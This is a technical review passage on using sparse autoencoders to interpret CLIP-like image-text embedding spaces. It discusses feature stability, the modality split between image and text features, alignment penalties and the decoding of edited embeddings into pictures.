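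A set of similar images still doesn't show what a feature responds to. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found that the average of this score barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. They instead matched features to attributes, such as a spotted breast, that people had labelled in bird photographs. Then they used an image generator to change one attribute at a time and checked whether the matching features switched on or off.

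With a TopK SAE, the match with the labels kept improving up to 2,048 features, but the response to the edits peaked much earlier and then fell sharply. When the team removed one kind of object at a time from everyday scenes, the response usually declined beyond about 512 to 1,024 features. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderately sized dictionaries. The bird dataset has only about 12,000 photographs, so larger dictionaries may work better with more data.

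### Fixed word lists and attention heads

Before SAEs became common for CLIP, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, used a dictionary of 10,000 common words and 5,000 two-word phrases. They centred the image and word embeddings separately, because the modality gap otherwise prevents sums of words from matching images. For each image embedding $x$, they then solved

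$$\min_{w\ge 0}\;\|Cw-x\|^2+2\lambda\sum_i w_i$$

where the columns of $C$ are the word embeddings and $w$ holds their weights. The second term favours small total weights. In the toy example it would choose "dog" plus "snow", with a total of 1.5, over "dog" plus "beach", with 2.7.

The resulting descriptions use about 5 to 20 words per image and need no separate naming step. In the "woman" class of CIFAR-100, for example, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts. When Bhalla and colleagues set the weights for glasses to zero, accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%. This edit changed the word-based reconstruction, so it shows that the weights separate the two properties but not how CLIP itself uses them. The reconstructions also had low cosine similarity to the original embeddings, often no higher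 than reconstructions from a random dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to non-semantic information in CLIP, but the fixed list also lacked some concepts, since adding ImageNet's class names, many of them animal species, improved accuracy considerably.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split CLIP's image embedding into contributions from individual attention heads and image patches. They can do this because the vision transformer adds up the outputs of its layers, and each attention layer's output is a sum over heads, which combine information from the patches. Their algorithm, TextSpan, starts with a list of descriptions written by ChatGPT and picks the one whose direction explains the most variation in a head's output. It then removes that direction and repeats.

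Some attention heads specialise in shapes, colours, counting or locations. Replacing the direct contributions of all but the last four attention layers with their averages hardly changed accuracy, although earlier layers still affect the result through the later ones. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which backgrounds can mislead a classifier about the kind of bird, removing the heads linked to the background raised accuracy for the worst group from 48% to 73%.

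*Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) extended TextSpan to several CLIP models and used ChatGPT to label the heads. SAEs have largely replaced fixed word lists because they can find directions nobody has supplied a word for. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains CLIP itself to produce long, sparse, non-negative embeddings, so it needs no separate SAE.

### Four measures of a learned dictionary

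*Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of SAEs on shared text-image spaces. It covers CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, a model trained to predict image patches and text in sequence. For each model, the team used 600,000 embeddings of COCO images and captions. They compared five methods of learning a dictionary, chose BatchTopK for its slightly better balance of sparsity and accuracy, and used dictionaries of 4,096 features. Four measures describe the results. In these measures, $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, and a bar means an average over the data.

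| Measure | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | $\bar z_i$ | How much the SAE uses the feature |
| Stability | Average of $d_i\cdot d'_{i}$ after pairing the features of two dictionaries as well as possible | How similar the dictionaries from two training runs are |
| Modality score | $\bar z_i^{\text{img}}/(\bar z_i^{\text{img}}+\bar z_i^{\text{txt}})$ | 1 if only images activate the feature, 0 if only texts do |
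| Bridge score | $\overline{z_i^{\text{img}}z_j^{\text{txt}}}\times(d_i\cdot d_j)$ | How strongly features $i$ and $j$ link images to their captions |

Suppose 2% of images activate a feature with strength 3, and 2% of captions activate it with strength 1. Its average activation is 0.06 over all images and 0.02 over all captions, so its modality score is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.02), or 0.75. A score of 0.5 means only that the two averages are equal, so a feature that responded to photographs of dogs and captions about buses could have that score.

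The bridge score measures how much a pair of features adds to the similarity between matching images and captions. The dot product of a reconstructed image embedding and a reconstructed caption embedding is the sum of $z_i^{\text{img}}z_j^{\text{txt}}(d_i\cdot d_j)$ over all pairs of features, and the bridge score is one term of this sum, averaged over matching images and captions. But CLIP ranks captions by their relative similarity to an image, so two features that are active in almost every image and caption can have a high bridge score without helping to distinguish the right caption from the others. Subtracting the score for shuffled image-caption pairs would remove this effect.

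### Which features return in a second run

The team trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings with different random seeds. Average stability was 0.16 across all 4,096 features, but 0.92 for the 512 features with the most energy in each run. If those 512 are similarly stable within the full comparison, the other 3,584 must average about 0.05.

The reconstruction loss explains the difference. The 512 features account for about 99% of the total energy, so a poor direction for one of them raises the error on many embeddings, and training corrects it. A feature that is rarely active barely affects the loss, so its direction depends largely on the random starting point. Common features include "red" and "two women", while rare ones include "yaks" and "valentines day hearts". A rare feature can have a clear meaning and still be missing from the next run. Energy also depends on the dataset,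 so "yaks" would have more energy in a collection of wildlife photographs, where yaks are more common.

SAEs can be more consistent than the figure of 0.16 suggests. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of SAE on CLIP, an image-only model and two language models, and found an average similarity across seeds of about 0.71. Replacing the encoder with a search for the best weights for each input raised it to 0.84. The larger dictionaries from this method also contained finer features. One feature for golden retrievers in a small dictionary corresponded to six in a larger one, including features for fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. In tests on artificial data with known directions, methods with more consistent dictionaries also recovered the true directions better (correlation 0.90). This supports repeated training as a check, although every run could still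 make the same mistake.

Papadimitriou and colleagues also trained SAEs on seven mixtures of images and texts, from five images per text to five texts per image. The larger a modality's share of the mixture, the more features the SAE learned for it. The number of features for each modality therefore depends more on the SAE's training data than on the model. The high-energy features looked similar across the mixtures, but the evidence for this comes from UMAP plots and is weaker than the evidence for stability across seeds, which was measured.

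### Features that respond to one modality

In all four models, most features responded almost entirely to images or almost entirely to text, and these features accounted for nearly all the energy. But many of their directions had little to do with modality. A substantial number did barely better than chance when used individually to classify embeddings as image or text.

The cut-off in the SAE can explain this contrast. Suppose a feature scores 0.50 for a photograph of a dog and 0.40 for its caption, and the cut-off is 0.45. The SAE keeps the feature for the photograph and sets it to zero for the caption. If this happens consistently, the modality score is 1, although the original scores differed by only 0.10. A modality score near 1 or 0 is therefore weak evidence that the model itself represents the concept in only one modality. Yan and colleagues classify most features as cross-modal,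 but their definition includes every feature within one standard deviation of the mean, which covers about two-thirds of any bell-shaped distribution.

### Reading the VLM-Explore map

Papadimitriou and colleagues released their dictionaries with VLM-Explore, an interactive map in which each point is a feature rather than an image or a caption. UMAP places the points according to the features' directions. Larger points represent features with more energy, and colour shows the modality score. Clicking on a point shows the COCO examples that activate the feature most strongly and draws lines to the features with the highest bridge scores, with thicker lines for higher scores. For example, a text feature for "banana" has lines to image features for bananas on a table, in someone's hand or cut up, even though these are far away on the map.

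The map is useful for finding features that may be related across modalities and for checking their examples. As on any UMAP plot, distances between points are unreliable. A small point may have no counterpart in a second training run. The tool draws lines to the highest-scoring partners, so a line doesn't necessarily mean the link is strong. The lines describe correlations in the SAE's activations, so they can't show whether changing a feature would change what the model does.

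### How features get their names

An SAE feature initially has only a number. To name it, researchers usually collect the images or texts that activate it most and look for a common theme, or have a large model do so. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) has one model describe each top image and another turn the descriptions into candidate names. The second model then scores the names and discards those that describe the background or don't help with classification. This makes the names more useful for a classifier, but a feature that responds to snow could be named after an animal often photographed in snow.

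The name also depends on the information given to the labelling model. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (Lanza, Lee and Wermter, 2026) studied an SAE on the hidden states of the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT. An earlier method had shown the labelling model five images with all the inactive patches blacked out. Lanza and colleagues added the question and answer that accompanied each image. They then used CLIP to check whether each name fitted its source images better than all the other names did. The right name came first 45% of the time, up from 15%. However, the new method named only 602 features from their image examples, compared with 1,391 before, and those 602 may have been easier to name.

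The same feature can get different names depending on whether it is named from images or from texts. In Yan and colleagues' SAE, the images that most activated feature 667 contained ocean blue, while its top captions mentioned snow, a red leather belt and a drum. Lanza and colleagues call a feature multimodal if its image-based and text-based names are similar enough, but the count depends heavily on the threshold. Of 249 features with both names, 223 qualified at a threshold of 0.70, 132 at 0.80 and 23 at 0.90.

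Even an accurate description of the top examples may not describe the feature as a whole. Klotz and colleagues discuss two common causes:

- In feature splitting, one concept is spread over several features. "Striped belly" may be divided between a feature for stripes and one for bellies.
- In feature absorption, a general feature has gaps that more specific features fill. A "dog" feature might stay inactive for poodles because there is a separate "poodle" feature.

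A better test of a name is whether it predicts activations on new examples, including examples that should not activate the feature. Lanza and colleagues ran this test on names based on text. In about 78% of cases, a language model given only the name and a sentence correctly predicted whether the feature was active. The edited image pairs used by Klotz and colleagues are a stricter test because the images in each pair differ in only one attribute.

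### Altering a feature in a vision encoder

Pach and colleagues tested whether SAE features affect the output of LLaVA-1.5, which combines a CLIP image encoder with a language model. They placed an SAE after the encoder, set one feature to a chosen value in every image patch, and passed the reconstructed vectors to the unchanged language model. With a blank white image and the instruction "Write me a short love poem", raising a "pencil" feature first added attributes of pencils to the poem and eventually made it entirely about pencils. Setting the "knife" feature to increasingly negative values made LLaVA first describe the knives in a photograph as wooden utensils and then omit them, though it still mentioned the strawberries and the cutting board.

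In a larger test, they asked LLaVA to say in one word what an image showed, before and after setting a feature to 100. They then measured the CLIP similarity between that word and the 16 images that most activated the feature.

| Input | Features tested | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| White image | 1,000 | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 ImageNet photographs | 10 | 0.211 | 0.263 |

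For comparison, images had an average similarity of 0.185 with random class names and 0.283 with the correct ones. Altering the feature raised the similarity by about half the difference between these two averages. The paper reports this as an improvement of about 22% over the score before the change.

As with any steering experiment, these results don't show that LLaVA normally relies on the features. The table also lacks a control with random directions of equal strength, which would show how much of the effect is specific to each feature. Setting a feature's activation to zero, its normal minimum, removes its contribution. The negative values go further and push the vector in the opposite direction.

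Replacing the patch vectors with reconstructions can also change the answer by itself, because an SAE never captures everything. A cleaner way to set feature $k$ to the value $\alpha$ is to keep the original vector and add only the intended change:

$$x'=x+(\alpha-z_k)\,d_k$$

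## Testing whether images and text share a concept

If a model has one concept of a dog, the same SAE feature should activate for a photograph of a dog and the caption "a dog". Papadimitriou and colleagues found that most features instead respond almost entirely to one modality, so the photograph and caption usually don't share a dog feature. Researchers now call this pattern the modality split.

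*Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) defines the extreme case, a fully split dictionary, as one in which no image activates the same feature as any text. A photograph's code, its list of feature activations, then has a dot product of zero with every caption's code, so the codes can't be used to match photographs to captions. Real dictionaries are only partly split. Kaushik and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs with 30.3% accuracy using codes from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, compared with 68.6% using CLIP's own embeddings.

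The split also makes features hard to name. The same team trained a classifier for blonde hair on CLIP's image embeddings and listed the features that contributed most, naming each after the word or phrase with the most similar embedding. The list included "cactus" and "heron" with an ordinary SAE, but "blond girl" and "blonde woman" with an SAE designed to share features between modalities. A feature that only images activate may have no close match among text embeddings, so the nearest phrase can be almost arbitrary.

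The split has three competing explanations. The model may pair separate image and text concepts, it may have shared concepts that ordinary SAEs miss, or it may represent the same concept with a different direction in each modality.

### Concepts linked in pairs

Papadimitriou and colleagues favour the first explanation. In their dictionaries, an image feature for surfboards has high bridge scores with a cluster of text features for related descriptions. Each pair adds to the similarity between an image and its caption, even though neither feature responds to both modalities.

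Such pairs are weak evidence for this explanation, because they must exist in any split dictionary of a space where captions match their images. A fully split dictionary has only one-modality features, so the similarity between a caption and its image can only come from pairs of them. A more informative test would be to measure how much of the similarity comes from these pairs when the dictionary also contains shared features.

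In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues measured this by dividing the total bridge score of pairs with at least one two-modality feature by the total for pairs of one-modality features. For an ordinary SAE on the smaller of two CLIP models, the ratio was 0.33, so one-modality pairs contributed about three times as much. The ratio was 1.57 for the larger CLIP and 8.7 for a large OpenCLIP model (an open reproduction of CLIP). It also varied with the type of SAE. On the smaller CLIP, it was 1.98 for a TopK SAE and 0.97 for a BatchTopK SAE. Whether one-modality pairs contribute more therefore depends on both the model and the SAE.

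A feature counts as two-modality if images account for between 5% and 95% of its energy (its average squared activation), which is a generous threshold. Dhimoïla and colleagues report that most features lie near 0%, 50% or 100%, so moving the threshold changes little.

### The Iso-Energy assumption

Dhimoïla and colleagues themselves favour the second explanation, that ordinary SAEs miss shared concepts. Their Iso-Energy assumption states that a truly shared concept has the same energy in both modalities. For feature $k$ with activation $z_k$,

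$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}\left[z_k^2\right]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}\left[z_k^2\right]$$

To find such features, they added an alignment term to the SAE's usual loss. For a batch of $b$ images and their captions, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}-\frac{\beta}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\cos\left(z_i^{\text{img}},z_i^{\text{txt}}\right)$$

The second term lowers the loss when an image and its caption have similar codes. This is stricter than the assumption, which concerns only averages over all images and all texts. The team calls the result an aligned SAE. Its encoder uses matching pursuit, which picks the feature that best fits the embedding, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats until it has picked 20 features.

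The weight $\beta$ has to be small. Below about 0.0001 it had almost no effect, and above 0.001 some features became active for every input. Such features make codes more similar without representing anything the inputs share. If a photograph and a caption both activate a constant feature with strength 3, and each also activates a different feature with strength 1, their codes have a cosine similarity of 9/10, whether or not the caption fits the photograph.

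The team tested the method on artificial embeddings whose true dictionary they knew. They matched learned features to true ones and measured the cosine similarity of their activation patterns, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Artificial data | Ordinary SAE | Aligned SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts have almost the same direction in both modalities | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Corresponding concepts have clearly different directions | 0.83 | 0.81 |

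Both SAEs explained at least 99% of the variance in every case. The second row shows that the alignment term did not create false shared features when the directions were far apart. But 0.52 is a partial recovery, and the test did not include moderately similar directions.

The alignment term raised the ratio of bridge scores in all six real models. The ratio rose from 0.33 to 4.23 in the smaller CLIP and by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9 in the other five. The paper describes the increase as more than tenfold across models, which is true only of the smaller CLIP.

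### Removing the one-modality features

If the match between images and captions depends on two-modality features, removing the other features should preserve it. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested this by rebuilding each embedding from its two-modality features alone. In the smaller CLIP, this reduced the distance between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding from 0.72 to 0.04.

The paper states that this closes the gap without harming performance, but its tables show some losses. The next table gives the average change from the SAE's full reconstructions across the six models. The retrieval scores are the percentage of searches that rank the right partner first among 256 candidates.

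| Test | Two-modality features only | Each modality's mean subtracted instead |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval on LAION, the SAE's training data | −2.6 points | +1.0 point |
| Retrieval on COCO | −5.2 points | +0.4 points |
| Zero-shot classification on ImageNet | +0.7 points | +2.0 points |

Removing one-modality features reduced performance most in the smaller CLIP, from 88.2% to 76.0% on LAION, while the large OpenCLIP model stayed at 96.4%. Subtracting the means preserves performance better but leaves images and texts distributed differently. In the smaller CLIP, a classifier based on distances to nearby images could still tell captions from images with 99% accuracy after the means were subtracted. After one-modality features were removed, its accuracy was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

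All these changes start from reconstructions, which perform worse than the original embeddings. For the smaller CLIP, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 60% with the original embeddings to 35% after reconstruction. The test therefore shows that two-modality features carry most of the matching information that the SAE preserved, but not that they carry all the matching information in CLIP.

The high-energy text features had an average cosine similarity of about 0.96 with one another. Nearly every text activated one of them, but no two were ever active together. They work like a single "this is a text" feature that the SAE has divided into several. Something similar may explain part of the split between image and text features in Papadimitriou and colleagues' dictionaries, where the features that best distinguish images from texts also tend to have very high energy.

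### Vector arithmetic with the shared part

A practical use of shared features is to edit an image embedding with words. Adding the embedding of "is not red but blue" to that of a photograph of a ruby should give something close to a photograph of a sapphire. In a toy space, the three numbers represent red, blue and modality, with 0.6 for images and −0.6 for texts:

| Vector | Value |
|---|---|
| Photograph of a ruby | (1, 0, 0.6) |
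| "is not red but blue" | (−1, 1, −0.6) |
| Ordinary sum | (0, 1, 0) |
| Sum using only the shared part of the text | (0, 1, 0.6) |
| Photograph of a sapphire | (0, 1, 0.6) |

The ordinary sum has the right colour but no longer looks like an image embedding. Restricting the text to its shared part solves this.

Dhimoïla and colleagues tried both sums on FashionIQ, a dataset of clothing photographs with captions that describe how a target differs from a starting image. For SigLIP 2, a classifier could distinguish the ordinary sums from real image embeddings with 99% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 61% for the restricted sums. The retrieval score, an average of how often the target appeared in the top 10 and the top 50, rose by only 0.002 to 0.018 across the six models.

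The toy space shows why, since changing the query's third number shifts all the scores equally if every candidate is a photograph with the same third number. The restriction matters more when a later step needs a realistic image embedding. The experiment doesn't test subtracting the average text embedding from the caption's embedding, which might achieve much of the same effect without an SAE.

### The same concept in different directions

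According to the third explanation, the two modalities share concepts but not directions. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, call this cross-modal feature heterogeneity. In their model, an image $x$ and its caption $y$ contain the same concepts with the same strengths $z_i$, but concept $i$ has the direction $\phi_i$ in images and $\psi_i$ in text:

$$x=\sum_i z_i\,\phi_i,\qquad y=\sum_i z_i\,\psi_i$$

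They prove that training for reconstruction alone then splits each concept into two features. Suppose there are $n$ concepts and the SAE has at least $2n$ features. As concepts become rarer, so that an input rarely contains more than one, the best reconstruction comes from giving each $\phi_i$ and each $\psi_i$ its own feature. For example, if the two directions for "dog" have a cosine similarity of 0.489, one feature halfway between them leaves (1 − 0.489)/2, or about 26%, of the squared length unexplained in each modality, while two separate features leave none unexplained. The proof uses an SAE with one active feature at a time, which is much simpler than the SAEs in real studies.

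An SAE with fewer than $2n$ features has to use the same feature for some directions. It tends to merge the directions with the smallest angle between them, whatever they mean. For example, it might merge "dog" and "wolf" in images before it merges "dog" in images with "dog" in text.

To measure the angles in CLIP, Lee and colleagues trained one SAE on images and another on texts. For each of 65 object categories from COCO, they found the feature in the image SAE that best indicated whether an image contained the object, and the feature in the text SAE that best indicated whether a caption mentioned it. The directions of the two features had an average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) of 0.511, which corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees. Unrelated directions in such a space would be close to 90 degrees apart, so the image and text directions for a category are partly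 aligned.

Some of the 61 degrees may come from the SAEs, because two training runs never find exactly the same directions. As a control, the team compared features from different runs that tended to be active for the same inputs. The average cosine distance was 0.168 between two image SAEs, 0.170 between two text SAEs and 0.560 between an image SAE and a text SAE. If errors in different runs are independent, dividing the cosine similarity between modalities (0.44) by the similarity within them (0.83) corrects for them. The result is only 0.53, so such errors would explain little of the difference.

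However, the distance between modalities fell to 0.27, an angle of about 43 degrees, for pairs in which both features were among the most stable 5%. Stable features may be better estimates. They may also represent common concepts, which Lee and colleagues suspect contrastive training aligns more strongly. The control can't separate these possibilities without a matching figure for stable features within each modality.

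The two features may also represent slightly different things. The best image feature for "dog" might respond to dogs on sofas, while the best text feature responds to the word "puppy". The category test has no within-modality control to show how much this affects the results.

Lee and colleagues also prove that if images and their captions are not perfectly similar, at least one concept must have different directions in images and text. That concept need not be an object such as a dog or a surfboard. Their model has no separate term for a constant offset between modalities, so a single concept present in every pair, such as "being an image or a text", would satisfy the theorem even if every other concept had identical directions.

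### Why several dictionaries fit the same data

The second and third explanations can describe exactly the same vectors. Suppose a photograph of a dog has the embedding (0.87, 0.5) and its caption has (0.87, −0.5), which puts them about 60 degrees apart. Two dictionaries reconstruct both perfectly:

| Dictionary | Code for the photograph | Code for the caption | Cosine similarity of the codes |
|---|---|---|---|
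| "dog in images" at (0.87, 0.5), "dog in texts" at (0.87, −0.5) | 1 × "dog in images" | 1 × "dog in texts" | 0 |
| "dog" at (1, 0), "image" at (0, 1), "text" at (0, −1) | 0.87 × "dog" + 0.5 × "image" | 0.87 × "dog" + 0.5 × "text" | 0.75 |

A researcher using the first dictionary would report that the modalities represent dogs in different directions, while one using the second would report a shared concept plus a modality marker. CLIP computes a similarity of about 0.5 in both cases because it uses the embeddings, not the dictionary.

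Telling which description is better requires looking at many concepts. For 100 concepts, the first description needs 200 features. The second needs only 102 if the same "image" and "text" features serve all the concepts, but up to 300 if each concept differs between modalities in its own way. The second also activates an extra feature for each input, so an SAE with a strict limit on active features may tend to learn the first.

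Dhimoïla and colleagues built this ambiguity into their artificial data, so that a dictionary with shared features and one with separate image and text features both reproduce it exactly. They treat the shared dictionary as the true one when the image and text versions of each concept nearly coincide, and the separate dictionary as the true one when the two versions are far apart. The alignment term helped when the versions nearly coincided, but Lee and colleagues' estimate for CLIP, 0.489, is well short of that, so this case may not resemble the real model.

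Kaushik and colleagues prove a more general result. If a split dictionary reconstructs a set of matching pairs using at most $K$ features per embedding, another dictionary can do so with at most $K+1$ and give the two embeddings in each pair overlapping codes. So the data don't make the split necessary. But the guarantee requires a separate extra feature for each pair. A feature specific to one photograph and its caption is hardly a concept, and the theorem doesn't show that a compact shared dictionary exists.

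### Do alignment penalties discover shared concepts or impose them?

Lee and colleagues analysed alignment penalties for a single concept whose two directions have cosine similarity $\rho$. With a simplified version of the Iso-Energy penalty, the SAE merges the two directions into one feature once the weight $\lambda$ exceeds

$$\lambda^*=\frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}$$

The threshold is about 0.02 for nearly parallel directions with $\rho=0.98$, and about 0.69 for $\rho=0.489$. A light penalty therefore merges only directions that almost coincide, which is close to discovering a shared concept, while a heavy penalty also merges directions that are far apart and makes the reconstruction worse. These weights are not on the same scale as Dhimoïla and colleagues' $\beta$, so the formula doesn't determine which case applies to their SAEs. They choose the largest $\beta$ that lowers explained variance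 by less than 0.05, which favours merging.

Kaushik and colleagues' group-sparse loss works differently. For an image code $z$ and a caption code $w$, it adds a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_i\sqrt{z_i^2+w_i^2}$$

If the image activates one feature with strength 1 and the caption activates another with strength 1, the sum is 2. If both activate the same feature, the sum is about 1.41. During training, the method also hides the same random set of features from an image and its caption, so that both must be encoded with the same remaining features. This raised ImageNet accuracy with codes from 30.3% to 37.3%, still far below CLIP's own 68.6%.

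More sharing doesn't guarantee that the right features are shared. Lee and colleagues tested this by counting how many of the 65 categories had their best image feature and best text feature at the same position in the code. The positions matched for 16 categories in an ordinary SAE trained on both modalities, 18 in one with the Iso-Energy penalty, and only 5 in one with the group-sparse loss. This counts against the group-sparse loss as a way of discovering concepts, although the test is strict, because if an SAE has two equally good dog features, the best one may differ between modalities.

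Lee and colleagues' own method trains separate SAEs for images and texts, then pairs features that tend to be active for the same image-caption pairs, without changing the features' directions. It gave the right match for 29 categories, more than any other method but still fewer than half.

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) explicitly forces images and text to share features. Its SAE processes CLIP's image embedding, CLIP's text embedding and an embedding from the image model DINO. It adds up the three scores for each feature, keeps the features with the highest totals, and makes all three inputs use them. Each input has its own decoder, so "dog" can have the same position in every code but a different direction in each space.

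To check whether a feature had the same meaning in every space, the team compared the labels of the 50 examples that activated it most in each one. The average overlap was 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.26 when each input chose its own features. Part of this agreement follows from the design, which selects features by their total score. If a photograph has a dog score of 5 and its caption, "a red sofa", has 0.5, the total of 5.5 may be high enough to select the dog feature for the caption too. The result shows that one list of features can serve several models, but not that the models had the same list before training.

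Better visual features can also improve agreement between images and text without training features to be shared across modalities. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained an SAE on hidden states of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. They added a loss that applies only to image patches, grouped into regions by position and by how strongly they attend to one another. The loss encourages features to cover a whole region and different regions to use different features. A language model then judged whether each feature's image and text examples had the same meaning. The share of consistent features rose by 4.3% at layer 5. This gain is small, but it suggests that some apparent disagreement between modalities comes from badly separated visual features.

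### What each method gives up

The studies use different data and dictionaries, so the figures below are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Same direction in both modalities? | Reconstruction compared with an ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Iso-Energy penalty | Yes | Explained variance falls from 85.9% to 83.7% on the smaller CLIP; almost unchanged on five other models |
| Group-sparse loss, as tested by Lee and colleagues | Yes | Error rises from 0.090 to 0.105 |
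| SPARC | No | Explained variance falls from 73% to 66% for CLIP images and from 87% to 73% for CLIP texts |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | No | Error falls from 0.090 to 0.089 |

SPARC compares its constrained model with a version that selects features separately for each input. The constraint raised the explained variance for DINO from 7% to 69%.

Separate SAEs also did best at finding the right COCO caption with codes from CLIP, ranking it first for 16.0% of images, compared with 7.1% for the group-sparse loss and 4.7% for the Iso-Energy penalty. The 4.7% figure may be lower than Dhimoïla and colleagues' method would achieve, because Lee and colleagues added the penalty to a TopK SAE rather than one with matching pursuit.

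The advantage largely disappears in a large OpenCLIP model. Separate SAEs found the right caption for 27.4% of images, compared with 26.5% for an ordinary shared SAE, and the shared SAE was better at classifying ImageNet photographs (50.9% against 42.4%). This agrees with the high ratio of bridge scores that Dhimoïla and colleagues found for a large OpenCLIP model. Both results suggest that the modality split is much milder in some models than in the smaller CLIP used in most of these tests.

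### A measurement that would decide

The best test would estimate concept directions without an SAE. To find the image direction for "dog", a researcher could take photographs that differ only in whether they contain a dog, average the embeddings of each group, and subtract one average from the other. Doing the same with captions that differ only in whether they mention a dog gives the text direction. Any constant offset between image and text embeddings cancels in the subtractions.

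The researcher must then correct the cosine similarity between the two directions for noise, which can be estimated by splitting each modality's examples in half and comparing the halves. If the corrected similarity is close to 1 for most of several hundred concepts, the modalities share those directions, and ordinary SAEs split them artificially. If it stays near 0.5, Lee and colleagues are right that the directions differ. The researcher could also check whether the remaining differences point the same way for many concepts. If they do, a few modality features could account for them, much as in the second toy dictionary.

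This would settle how the space is arranged, but not whether the difference affects the model's behaviour. To test that, the researcher could separately add the image direction and the text direction for "dog", at equal strength, to photographs without dogs, and compare how CLIP ranks the captions in each case. In a similar experiment, Lee and colleagues added image directions for absent objects to photographs and searched for pictures of those objects, but they did not compare an image direction with the text direction for the same concept.

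## Turning an altered embedding back into a picture

Ranking captions by their similarity to an altered embedding shows how closely it matches those captions, but not what else has changed. Some researchers therefore generate images from the original and altered embeddings and compare them. The comparison can reveal a change that nobody thought to test for. The images can also show things that the embeddings don't contain, because a picture holds far more detail than an embedding.

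### Two ways to make a vector visible

A common version of CLIP turns a small colour image, stored as 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels, three values each), into an embedding of 512 numbers. Many different images therefore have almost the same embedding, and every decoding method has to produce just one of them.

Pixel optimisation starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the encoder returns roughly the chosen vector. As Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, explain, adjusting the pixels freely gives an image that matches the vector almost perfectly but looks like meaningless noise. They get recognisable pictures by building the image from layers $P_r$ at many resolutions, from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels, and adjusting all the layers together:

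$$I=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_r \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

The coarse layers can hold only broad areas of colour, which steers the search away from fine noise. The method also shifts the image and adds noise at every step, so a pattern must still match the vector when slightly disturbed. It takes 100 steps and needs no trained image generator. Other constraints work less well. *Readout Representation* (2025) used an untrained network to produce the pixels, and the results for CLIP were unstable and often just a single flat colour.

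The alternative is a generator trained on many images to turn an embedding into a picture. Researchers can assemble one from existing parts. *Structured Visual Landscape* (2026), for example, combines the image generator Stable Diffusion with an IP-Adapter, an add-on that feeds CLIP embeddings into the generator.

*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) reconstructs images from CLIP's 14 × 14 patch vectors. Each vector has 768 numbers, for a total of 150,528, as many as the image itself has. A sharp reconstruction from these vectors is therefore little evidence of what the single embedding holds.

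### One edit, step by step

The best-known recipe comes from unCLIP, a generator that Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, trained to invert CLIP's image encoder. To turn a photograph of a landscape in winter into one in autumn, a researcher would:

1. Compute the photograph's embedding $z_i$.
2. Run the generator's noise removal backwards to find the starting noise $x_T$ from which it would reproduce the photograph.
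3. Subtract the embedding of "a photo of a landscape in winter" from that of "a photo of a landscape in fall", and scale the difference to length 1 to get $z_d$.
4. Add a multiple of $z_d$ to the photograph's embedding and rescale the sum to length 1:

$$z'=\frac{z_i+\alpha z_d}{\|z_i+\alpha z_d\|}$$

5. Generate a picture from $z'$ and $x_T$.

Ramesh and colleagues describe step 4 as rotating $z_i$ towards $z_d$ by a fraction $\theta$ of the angle between them, which produces the same vectors. They usually stop at a $\theta$ between 0.25 and 0.50. If the two vectors are at right angles, these limits correspond to $\alpha=0.41$ and $\alpha=1$. At $\alpha=1$, the text difference has as much weight as the photograph.

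In a toy space, the three numbers stand for landscape, season (negative for winter, positive for autumn) and modality:

| Vector | Value |
|---|---|
| Photograph of a landscape in winter | (0.64, −0.48, 0.6) |
| "a landscape in winter" | (0.64, −0.48, −0.6) |
| "a landscape in autumn" | (0.64, 0.48, −0.6) |
| Text difference, scaled to length 1 | (0, 1, 0) |
| Edited embedding, $\alpha=0.96$ | (0.64, 0.48, 0.6) |
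| Edited embedding, $\alpha=3$ | (0.24, 0.94, 0.22) |

With $\alpha=0.96$ the edit gives exactly the embedding of a photograph of an autumn landscape, because the subtraction cancels the modality offset. With $\alpha=3$ most of the landscape is gone, and the third number is 0.22, whereas it is 0.6 for every photograph in this space. No photograph therefore has this embedding, but a trained generator will still turn it into a picture.

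In practice, edits can have side effects, because a concept's direction in text may differ from its direction in images. One way to try to reduce them is to restrict the text to the features it shares with images, as Dhimoïla and colleagues did.

The starting noise $x_T$ carries whatever the embedding lacks, such as much of the exact layout. So if the hills stay in place after the edit, that is not evidence that the embedding recorded their position.

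### Earlier work, 2022 to 2024

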